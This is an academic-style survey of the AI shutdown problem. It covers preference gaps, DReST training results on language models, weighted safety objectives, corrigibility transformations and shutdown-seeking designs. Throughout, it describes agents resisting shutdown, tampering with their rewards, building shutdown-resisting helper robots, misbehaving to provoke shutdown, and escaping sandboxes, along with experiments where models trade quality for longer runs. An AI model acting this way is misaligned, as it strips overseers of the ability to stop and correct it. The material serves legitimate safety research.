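If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick the flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Thornley turns this into a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. An agent that meets it won't give anything up to make some outcomes more likely than others when it lacks a preference between them.

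Together with the previous result, this implies *Neutrality*. Suppose two lotteries cover the same lengths. If the first is at least as good as the second for every length, and better for at least one length, the agent chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

In Thornley's main example, an agent that values only paperclips notices that people want to shut it down. Resisting would use up one paperclip at the first step.

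| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Total clips if it stops after one step | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Total clips if it stops after two steps | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected clips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser resists the shutdown, because resisting has an expected utility of 1.8 and allowing it has 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options row by row and allows the shutdown, because doing so gives it one more clip in each row.

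This argument works only if resisting shutdown uses up resources. If it used no resources, resisting and not resisting would tie, and Neutrality would not rule out resisting. Thornley expects the condition to hold almost always, since an agent can't put the same time, energy or computing power into both blocking a switch and making paperclips. The Third Theorem showed that a patient agent would accept losses to influence its shutdown button, but a neutral agent would not accept any such loss.

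Thornley's earlier online essay on incomplete preferences used a similar condition called Timestep Dominance, which also compares options separately for each possible shutdown time. Both conditions fail to rank the options in many ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can take 1 dollar now, or invest and earn 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes before the next step, and investing is better if it doesn't, so neither option is better in both cases.

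### Maximising utility while ignoring the odds of shutdown

*Neutrality+* settles these decisions. Let $X_l$ be what option $X$ offers if the run has length $l$, and let $u_l$ be the agent's utility function for runs of that length. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_l p(l\mid X)\,u_l(X_l).$$

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves out the probabilities and picks the option with the highest value of

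$$\sum_l u_l(X_l).$$

This sum is meaningful only if the agent has an exchange rate between utility in short runs and utility in long ones. Trainers can set that rate by making the agent indifferent between two gambles, each with an equal chance of a short or long run. One pays an extra dollar only if the run is short, and the other pays it only if the run is long. The agent then values a dollar equally at both lengths.

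The proof of Neutrality+ also uses Transitivity and a version of the earlier condition about indifference-shifted lotteries. In the investment example, investing yields 0 dollars in a short run and 3 in a long one, written (0, 3), and taking the money yields (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to a slightly worse lottery, (0, 2.5), in which both lengths are equally likely. It is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.3), which moves 1.2 dollars from the long run to the short one at a one-for-one exchange rate. By Neutrality again, it prefers (1.2, 1.3) to (1, 1). By Transitivity, it therefore prefers investing to taking the money.

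Such an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. It may know that it can, but it leaves the probabilities out of its calculation. Designers can make it act as if early shutdown were likely or unlikely by changing the exchange rate. Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, by contrast, always plan as if nobody will press the button. Thornley sees a neutral agent's ability to take possible shutdown into account as an advantage.

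### Where the guarantee runs out

An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Neutrality doesn't prevent this, since the agent gives up nothing by building there. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

The agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown, which is why the first version of utility indifference failed. Thornley thinks this is less likely here because the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. Making a capable helper without neutrality would probably require a training process, which people could watch for. This argument depends on what is easy to build, since POST itself gives the agent no reason to keep its helpers stoppable.

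A subtler exception arises when the agent treats survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose it thinks that resisting successfully would show it can make 10 clips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting is then worth 0 + 10 and allowing is worth 1 + 3, so by Neutrality+ it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a feeble attempt, which in the worked example raises its chance of a longer run only from 10% to 10.01%. Even a weak, patchy aversion to tampering would also make resistance less attractive.

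Neutral agents can still have reasons to protect themselves. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting robot that expects the signal at the fifth step then has a reason not to walk into traffic before that step. But it would also have a reason to stop someone from cutting its power without sending the signal, so the argument covers only shutdown by the signal.

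### Training with a discount for repetition

Trainers could aim for POST with a reward function that Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). It is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small environment many times in a row and can't tell which round it is in or what it did before. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns it

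$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose a run of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first ten rounds. In round 11, another long run multiplies its reward by $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, whereas a short run multiplies it by about 1.69. The agent would benefit from alternating, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

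Two scores measure the result. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

$$\text{Usefulness}=\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\frac{E(C\mid L=l)}{\max E(C\mid L=l)},$$

where $L$ is the length of the run, $C$ is the value of the coins collected, and the maximum is over all possible policies. The Neutrality score measures how random the choice of length is:

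$$-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l).$$

When the agent can choose between two trajectory lengths, its neutrality score is 1 for an even split, about 0.29 for a split of 95 to 5, and 0 if it always chooses the same length. The score tests for POST, not the Neutrality condition, so an agent could score well and still violate that condition by giving up something it values to influence when it is shut down. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises DReST reward over more than one round gets the highest possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness.

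### What the agents learned

The first experiments used simple agents that moved around a small grid. In one grid, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more, and the agent could reach the most valuable coin only on the longer run. Agents that learned from an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, and had a mean Neutrality score of 0.20. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99. Their Usefulness was slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.94, and they learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

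Designers of a real system would rarely know $m$, the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving $m$ out in a grid with one coin for each length. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times the value of the other, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be enough.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them in grids they had not seen. With two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, DReST agents had Neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. They also scored 11% and 17% higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the randomness probably kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

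The experiments with language models used systems closer to those that developers want to control. In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues replaced their original results after finding that these were partly due to the order of the answer options. The new experiments tested four open-weight models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. Each training question described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and asked the model to choose both when it would shut down and how good its work would be. On new kinds of task, DReST models chose the better work almost every time. Their Neutrality scores were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward.

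Another test measured whether this training would make models less willing to accept lower scores in exchange for a longer run, a trade they had not been trained on. In one question, a model was writing a legal brief that would score 3 if it was shut down early and 9 if it was shut down later. The chance of early shutdown was 65%. The model could write a script that raised the chance of later shutdown from 35% to 75%, but doing so would lower both scores by 2. Writing the script raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. The table shows how often models took such offers, including on a follow-up test where the expected gain was only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

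| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Randomness alone can't explain the change, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that on the follow-up test. DReST models still took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved their work at one or both shutdown times without making it worse at either.

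However, on the main test every DReST model still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more. The result for gpt-oss-20b is especially hard to reconcile with the theory. Its Neutrality score was 0.88, close to the average of about 0.90 expected from a perfectly random model on that test, yet it gave something up to delay shutdown in 75% of cases. This is like being willing to let a coin decide and then giving something up to bias the coin. Thornley expects competent agents not to do this, and stronger models may be more consistent. In these models, training for POST made Neutrality more common but did not come close to guaranteeing it.

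Thornley also expects POST to be easier to train than good values, because the condition is simple and trainers can see how long a run lasted. The experiments haven't compared the two. If making POST hold reliably in new situations is as hard as teaching good values, POST would be a poor safeguard against failing to teach them.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful. In a grid where pressing a button lengthens the run and gives access to more coins, an ordinary agent presses it every time. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. The Usefulness score does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

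Thorstad compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying tax, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, about paying protection money for a parked car, and replies that the reasoning is mistaken only for someone who prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Its choices can still be bad for its users, who usually do prefer a long productive run to a short one.

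The loss doesn't depend on the agent choosing lengths at random, so it would continue after training. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another 100 dollars. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The user can expect about 100 dollars from honesty and 3 from theft, but the neutral agent steals, because theft yields one dollar more than honest work however long the agent runs.

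Thornley accepts this recklessness as a drawback and replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about theft. Developers would need to get POST right the first time, but could then make repeated attempts at everything else. This works for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but not if a reckless agent does something irreversible on its first run.

For a task-limited AI, part of the lost performance hardly matters, because the people who set its time limit can extend it themselves and would not want the machine to do so. The recklessness matters more, since a machine that is indifferent to provoking its own shutdown lacks an ordinary reason to behave well. Thorstad adds that this kind of drawback is worth accepting only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

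### Very small chances of carrying on

Neutrality+ also ignores the probabilities of different lengths, so very unlikely lengths count as much as likely ones. Suppose people order an agent to shut down, and it sees a one-in-a-million chance that the order will fail and it will run for one more step. It can use its last certain step to save its user's work, which is worth 1 however long it runs, or to prepare for the next step, which is worth 3 if that step comes and nothing otherwise. An expected utility maximiser would save the work. Under Neutrality+, saving is worth 1 + 1 across the two lengths and preparing is worth 0 + 3, so the agent prepares for the next step.

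The agent isn't resisting shutdown, since it gives up nothing to improve its chance of survival. But just before shutdown, it acts as though the order might well fail, which could interfere with an orderly shutdown. It can't rule out that failure, because Thornley's argument requires a competent agent to give every trajectory length some probability.

Designers could choose an exchange rate that gives less weight to long runs, but this would also discourage useful investments before any shutdown order was given. They could instead train the agent to care less about what happens after a shutdown order. That might work, but they would have to instil this preference in addition to POST.

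### Exploitation and changes of preference

A well-known objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent is due to have a long run with 4 facts. Someone offers it a short run with 4 facts instead, and it may accept because it has no preference between the two. They then offer a long run with 3 facts in exchange for the short run, and it may accept again for the same reason. The agent now has a run it ranks below the one it started with. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its preferences to avoid them, and would then no longer satisfy POST.

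The agent could also avoid the loss by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already given up. Thornley further replies that under Neutrality+ an agent ranks all same-length lotteries, and that a competent agent in the real world chooses only between those, so its preferences over its actual options are complete. On this view, training creates gaps in the agent's preferences between different lengths, and later their only effect is to make the agent ignore the odds of shutdown.

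This answers the original objection, but neutral agents also violate Independence, the condition that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same third lottery. As a result, an agent may want one thing before it hears some news and another afterwards, like the agent with the coin and the arm.

In an example adapted from Soares and colleagues, an agent has a 50% chance of bad news, after which it will complete a long run and earn 2 dollars. After good news, a long run would earn it 5 dollars, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the news is good. The robot raises the overall chance of a long run with 5 dollars from 0.1 to 0.4, which raises the average result of a long run from 2.50 to about 3.33 dollars. A short run earns 2 dollars with or without the robot,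 so the agent builds the robot if the robot is free. Once the news arrives, the agent will no longer give up anything to resist shutdown.

With these numbers, the agent builds the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents. Designers therefore have to make sure that an agent can't cheaply bind itself in advance, whether by building a robot or by rewriting its own preferences.

Thornley thinks people will often notice in time when a neutral agent binds itself, because the agent won't sacrifice anything to hide what it is doing. If binding itself takes few resources and the method that takes the fewest happens to be secret, Thornley expects the agent mostly to commit to shutting itself down at once unless it gets the very best news. That would be fairly safe, but the agent would abandon most of its jobs.

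## Goals rewritten to accept shutdown

POST makes an agent stoppable by leaving gaps in its preferences. A designer can also keep the preferences complete and rewrite the goal so that accepting shutdown scores better than avoiding it. For example, the agent could rank obedience above its task, or obey every shutdown order and receive the reward it would have earned by refusing. Its goal could even be its own shutdown. Each design requires someone to first define something difficult, such as which actions create a successor that nobody can correct.

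### What a single reward can't do

Nayebi begins *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* with a no-go result: no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of the 2015 requirements. The agent sees only part of the world and maximises its total discounted reward. Nayebi gives that world three special features:

- An action called OFF switches the agent off, after which it earns nothing more.
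- An action called REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the agent could otherwise earn.
- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function mistakenly scores them above zero.

The proof shows that an agent won't choose OFF if it expects more than zero reward from continuing, and that it will always choose REWIRE if it can. For example, if the best ordinary reward is 10 per step, the constant is 21 and the discount factor is 0.9, tampering is worth 210 in total, while ordinary work is worth at most 100. If the agent can get a very large reward only by going through a catastrophe, it will do so.

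Most of the result depends on the second and third features, which have little to do with off switches. Whether or not it has a switch, an agent will take control of its reward if that yields more than working, and a badly written reward will lead to bad behaviour. Only the first step concerns shutdown, and it uses neither feature, but nobody in the model presses a button or asks the agent to stop. The step shows only that an agent with something to gain from continuing won't switch itself off unprompted, and under the third of the 2015 requirements it shouldn't do so.

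A single reward function can also make an agent stop on request. If every step after a request earned −1, the agent would choose OFF, which is worth zero. It would then have a reason to prevent the request, as Soares and colleagues had already proved. So the no-go result adds little to the earlier theorems, and a designer who kept REWIRE out of the agent's reach would still face the same shutdown problem.

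### Safety objectives above the task

Nayebi's remedy is to score five things separately and give the safety objectives more weight than the task.

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2. Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, otherwise −1 |
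| 4. Caution | 0 for the least possible impact on the world, otherwise down to −1 |
| 5. The task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$. Each weight is larger than the next, and three of the gaps must be wide enough:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

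where $c_{\min}$ is the mildest impact penalty other than zero. Suppose $B$ is 10 and the mildest penalty is −0.1. Weights of 500, 350, 300, 250 and 1 then satisfy all three conditions. If the agent waits for permission and everything else goes as badly as possible, it scores 500 − 300 − 250 − 10 = −60. If it acts without permission and everything else goes perfectly, it scores −500 + 300 + 10 = −190. So it waits.

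Theorem 1 covers a single round of the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. Every optimal assistant waits for permission, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and minimizes its impact. Within those constraints, it does the task as well as it can. The result holds however much the assistant knows and however often the human makes mistakes, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on either. Deference that comes from uncertainty, by contrast, fades as the robot becomes more certain.

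Waiting can make the assistant less useful. In Garber and colleagues' example with two versions of an operating system, an assistant that always waits scores 1 on average, while the best assistant scores 7/4. But Nayebi's assistant can send messages, and the average rises to 2 if it tells the person which kind of code it has.

Once a designer has chosen the weights, the five scores add up to one number, so this agent is still an expected utility maximiser with complete preferences. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't apply to it because the design drops the condition that an agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the switch. In the example, bypassing the switch by acting without permission lowers the agent's score by 1,000 compared with waiting, whatever happens next. The design also drops the strict reading of the fifth 2015 requirement, since the agent pursues its task only within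 the limits set by the other objectives.

Having five objectives does not protect the agent from REWIRE either. Theorem 1 holds partly because the one-round game does not include that action. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for any change to the agent's own objectives and weights, but over many rounds a large enough constant would outweigh this penalty too.

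Thornley worried that an aversion to tampering might turn out too weak or too narrow. The weights keep it from being too weak, provided the task can never be worth more than $B$. Narrowness is harder to rule out. Among the true statements with the least impact, the assistant picks the one that leads to the best result on its task, given how the person will respond. It might therefore leave out a fact that would have made the person stop it. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit something crucial, and relies on the impact penalty to prevent this.

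### Learned objectives and longer runs

A real system would have to learn the five objectives, and it would make mistakes. For the one-round game, Nayebi bounds the chance that the assistant fails by acting without permission, switching itself off, lying or having more impact than it needed to. With the weights above, that chance is at most 10.5% if the learned score is never wrong by more than 0.1 and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by at most 0.1. Scores range from −1,410 to 810, so an error of 0.1 is about one part in 22,000 of the full range.

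The bound also has to hold for the largest error in any possible situation. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, but a system can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in rare cases, which are when people are most likely to need the switch.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. An assistant that has learned its objectives perfectly and plans perfectly never fails. With any error, the bound on failure grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ with each extra round, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.1, the bound for ten rounds adds up to about 1.1 billion times the bound for one.

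The discount factor has to be low because an impatient assistant has less reason to break a rule now for the sake of later rounds. Nayebi calculates that a designer can meet the theorem's conditions by adjusting the weights only if the factor is below 1/3, and often it must be lower still. That limit seems too high, because the first three weights, which must each be larger than the fourth, also add to the value of later rounds. Including them lowers the limit to 1/9. With a discount factor of 1/9, an assistant would prefer 12 facts now to 100 at the next step.

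For more patient assistants, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, or capping their size. Suppose each round's total must lie between −$K$ and $K$. The assistant can then gain at most $2K$ by obeying the rules in one round, but by the proof's estimate it could lose $2K\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in later rounds. When $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, this loss is at least as large as the gain, so simple clipping doesn't help. The design was meant to avoid Thornley's trade-off between patience and a safe off switch, but the trade-off remains.

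Two other parts of Theorem 3 give only weak guarantees. One concerns a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much control people have lost. Over ten rounds, the bound allows up to a 98.8% chance that this measure passes 0.5. The other gives a condition under which the assistant will do people more good than harm. It requires every safe round to be worth at least $B$, the most any round can be worth, and at exactly $B$ it allows no error.

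The theorem also covers successors, but mainly by assumption. Nayebi defines the action that creates a new agent so that the new agent inherits all five objectives. An assistant that wrote a quick control program for some machinery, as in the 2015 example, might not be taking that action.

### Obedience, benefit and modified agents

An agent can be perfectly correctable and still do harm. In Nayebi's proof, an action is worth −2 to people, leaving the agent off is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The correctable agent asks permission, gets it and acts, which leaves people worse off than if it had stayed off. Conversely, if the action is worth 0.5 and being off is worth 0, an agent that disables its switch and acts will benefit people without being correctable at all.

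The first kind of agent does no harm on average if two further assumptions hold: the overseer stops it whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and shutdown itself is not harmful on average. This seems a fair division of labour for a task-limited AI, but the quality of the results then depends on the overseer, and one who approves whatever the agent proposes gains little from its obedience.

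Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. No checking program can determine, for every modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does something forbidden if the program eventually stops running and otherwise does nothing. A checker that worked on every agent could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do for every program.

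The result is correct, but similar limits apply to almost any question about what arbitrary software will do. The result doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a particular agent that they built to be easy to verify. Nayebi also proves that checking becomes feasible if the checker looks only at a fixed number of steps. This exception suits a machine that should finish its job and stop, but a machine that behaves correctly for a thousand inspected steps could still misbehave on the next one.

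### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) keeps the agent's task the same and changes how the agent earns its reward. The method applies to any update of the agent's goal, and Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update.

It begins with a surprising step, which is to let the agent refuse updates at no cost. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend anything on blocking the button or deceiving its programmers. Every action then comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses any update that arrives, and $a_1$, which accepts it. The new reward is

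$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the agent accepts } (i=1)\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses } (i=0)\end{cases}$$

The first part is the total discounted reward that the agent would expect under its original goal $G$ if it took the action in situation $s$, refused any update and kept pursuing $G$. The agent earns this amount whether it accepts or refuses the update. The second part is a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting. The agent's new discount factor is zero, so it cares only about the reward for its current action and has no reason to protect its goal for later.

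Hudson's main example is a robot on a grid that must cross a tile to reach its target. The tile usually sends a shutdown signal, and a button off the direct route disables it. Suppose the target is worth 32, the discount factor is 0.95, and the tile sends the signal 90% of the time. The direct route takes four steps and the detour takes eight. With a bonus of 8, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
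|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2.6 | 34.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 21.2 | 29.2 |

With its original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers made refusal impossible, it would take the detour. With the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts the shutdown signal.

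The method also avoids the problem of the coin and the arm, because Hudson's agent considers what would happen if it refused to shut down. In that case, pressing the button would change nothing, including a coin that had landed tails. The agent therefore expects 5 utils with or without the arm, and won't give up any utility to build one.

Like Armstrong's agents, though, it plans as if no update will ever take effect. It might start a long project just before people are due to shut it down.

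### What the theorem requires

The transformed goal is corrigible by Theorem 3.1, in the sense that the best actions would always stay the same if the goal were guaranteed to survive updates. The original goal must be "basic", meaning that it places no value on what goal the agent has. For example, it can be to make paperclips but not to remain a paperclip maker.

Under the theorem, the agent also loses no performance on the original goal until someone requests an update. This result assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Holtman needed a similar assumption. Hudson expects most violations of it to favour the transformed goal, because people will probably cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction.

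Thornley's Third Theorem assumes that the agent has at least a little patience, and Hudson drops this condition. Thornley had warned that an agent with no patience would be useless, but Hudson's agent isn't, because the reward for its present action already includes a forecast of the distant future. A robot with this goal can take a step whose only benefit comes a year later, since the forecast counts that benefit now. It would also have no reason to choose REWIRE, because tampering changes only later rewards. Hudson proves a related result about agents that learn a slightly wrong version of the goal, provided that each reward arrives after the agent chooses an action and before it carries the action out.

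The agent therefore needs an accurate forecast of how well each action would turn out if it refused every update, and it has to refuse some updates during training to learn this. The design also gives the agent a working means of refusal, which other designers try to withhold. If training failed to make the agent care about the bonus, it could refuse people's corrections without losing anything it cared about.

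Hudson acknowledges that the agent has no incentive either to block an update or to allow it when it loses nothing by blocking, so people must ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting their update channels. The agent might also block a channel by accident while doing something useful.

To cover successors, Hudson extends the approach by letting the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates and by adding a penalty for creating agents that people can't correct. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst results the original goal allows, so the agent never gains by incurring it. In the 2015 construction example, the agent would choose 9.99 with the halting routine over 10 without it.

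However, the proof assumes that designers already know which actions create uncorrectable agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal as an approximation for now. This would miss the construction software, because nobody trained it. Identifying these actions is the hardest part of the fourth requirement and remains unsolved, since a designer who could list them all could simply forbid them.

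### Stopping an agent halfway through an action

People may want to interrupt a dangerous action as well as prevent the next one. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and if the chance of an interruption never changes which actions are best.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two equally long routes, and a supervisor on one of them might stop it. If its reward depends on the parcel arriving, it prefers the route without the supervisor. It has no preference if it is instead rewarded when it sets off, based on what its chosen route would achieve without interruptions.

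Theorem 3.5 generalises this. It assumes that the agent has many options, so that for every action there is another whose chance of leading to an update is greater than the total difference between the two actions' results when no update is made. Every interruptible goal is then "non-consequentialist", meaning that the reward depends only on the situation and the chosen action, not on what happens afterwards. The transformed goal meets this requirement, but the agent still takes consequences into account through the forecast. The theorem therefore rules out rewarding an agent for its results, but not building one that plans for them.

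### Tests on a grid

Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, two tiles could each shut the agent down 90% of the time, and only one of them was an authorised channel. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised tile, leave the authorised one alone and accept its signal. Hudson trained 64 agents of each kind. These are the results when both tiles were working at the start:

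| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the authorised tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra reward of 2 for accepting | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Extra reward of 128 for accepting | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |

Since the tile sent its signal only 90% of the time, 89% is close to the maximum. When the authorised tile was off from the start, every agent with the transformed goal reached the target, so accepting shutdown hadn't made them worse at the task. The agents that couldn't refuse behaved as the shutdown theorems predict. Most of them went out of their way to disable the tile, and the share that did so rose to 80% when the unauthorised tile was already off.

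The comparison with the extra rewards is less convincing. Reaching the target was worth 32, so agents offered 128 for accepting shutdown should have accepted, but 75% refused. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples in which they refused. The agents with the large reward probably hadn't unlearned this, so their results reflect slow learning as well as bad incentives.

In the second world, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update, which replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted updates 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates did so almost as often where fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% of the time where it was scarce.

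Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. The amount of ripe fruit they collected was also a third lower. Because they couldn't turn down the updates that did arrive, they still accepted an update 30% to 65% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was. That is more often than ordinary agents, but much less often than agents with the transformed goal.

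In a test with three language models, a prompt describing such a goal almost stopped them from disabling a monitor that could shut them down, but the prompt also told them outright not to disable it.

### Agents that want to be shut down

The simplest way to make an agent accept shutdown is to make shutdown its goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave this idea a formal basis in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They modelled death as a state in which an agent receives zero reward forever. An agent whose rewards are all positive avoids that state, and one whose rewards are all negative seeks it. They also warned that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk in itself.

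Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make it useful, its designers put obstacles between it and the off switch, and remove them when it has done its work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer the machine access in return for completing tasks. The machine does the tasks unless it has learned to hack the safe, in which case it switches itself off. The goal therefore also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

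Shutdown is a much easier goal to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as the machine's use of computing power falling below some threshold. The goal also leaves less room for excessive caution. A machine that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips might keep making more in case it has miscounted, but a machine that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded.

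Goldstein and Robinson's proposal abandons the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown. By Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers being off will reliably choose to cause its shutdown, and they accept this. Thorstad drops the same requirement from the shutdown problem for the narrower reason that people might want an agent to encourage shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic.

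### Misbehaving in order to be stopped

Soares and colleagues rejected agents of this kind because such agents might do damage to make people switch them off. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and ends in shutdown, but a serious threat would get the machine switched off within one hour. The machine has a strong reason to make the threat, because being switched off is its reward. Most other agents have a reason not to threaten people, because people switch off machines that threaten them.

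Goldstein and Robinson treat such behaviour as a sign that the designers have set up the environment badly. If a machine that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures, people can switch it off and try again with better incentives. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest shutting down a misbehaving machine slowly. People would immediately cut its computing power until it could do almost nothing, and finish the shutdown only later. Doing the job would then be the quicker way for the machine to reach its goal of being shut down.

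A slow shutdown would probably deter many minor kinds of misbehaviour. It does less to prevent harm that happens before anyone can respond, and the more alarming the act, the more likely people are to abandon the slow procedure and cut the power. Goldstein and Robinson ask critics to show that no environment could prevent such misbehaviour, but a developer needs to know that a particular environment will. Users of a task-limited AI rely on the switch to stop bad behaviour, so it is a serious defect if pressing the switch rewards that behaviour.

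The design has other gaps. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the machine may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so people could stop it but not freely correct it. They expect it to build successors that also seek shutdown, because it will have the same reasons people have to avoid unsafe ones. That seems optimistic, since a machine whose only goal is to be shut down has no obvious reason to influence what its successors do afterward. A machine whose goal was to stay off permanently might also try to prevent people from restarting it.

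*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value the steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. An agent trained to pursue shutdown may likewise come to value each step towards being off, which would give it a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

### A safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses the same goal as a backup for other safety methods. In one version, the machine's primary goal is to shut down, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to do its job well. Designers would put the machine inside two nested sandboxes (sealed computing environments), with the outer one as strong as possible, the inner one deliberately weak, and a simple shutdown button between them. Any machine able to escape the inner sandbox would find the button and press it.

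The weakness of the inner sandbox has to match the abilities that people worry about. If they worry about free access to the internet, designers could set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the machine visits it. If they worry about manipulation, designers could include puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than manipulating a real person. The valve would suit cases like the OpenAI model that left its test environment and broke into another company, but only if shutdown was the model's first goal.

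An ordinary off switch works only if people notice the danger and are willing to press it, and they may not want to lose a profitable machine. The valve needs neither. Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using it would never create a dangerous machine, under four assumptions:

1. Any dangerous set of abilities includes a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People will test a machine with abilities between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
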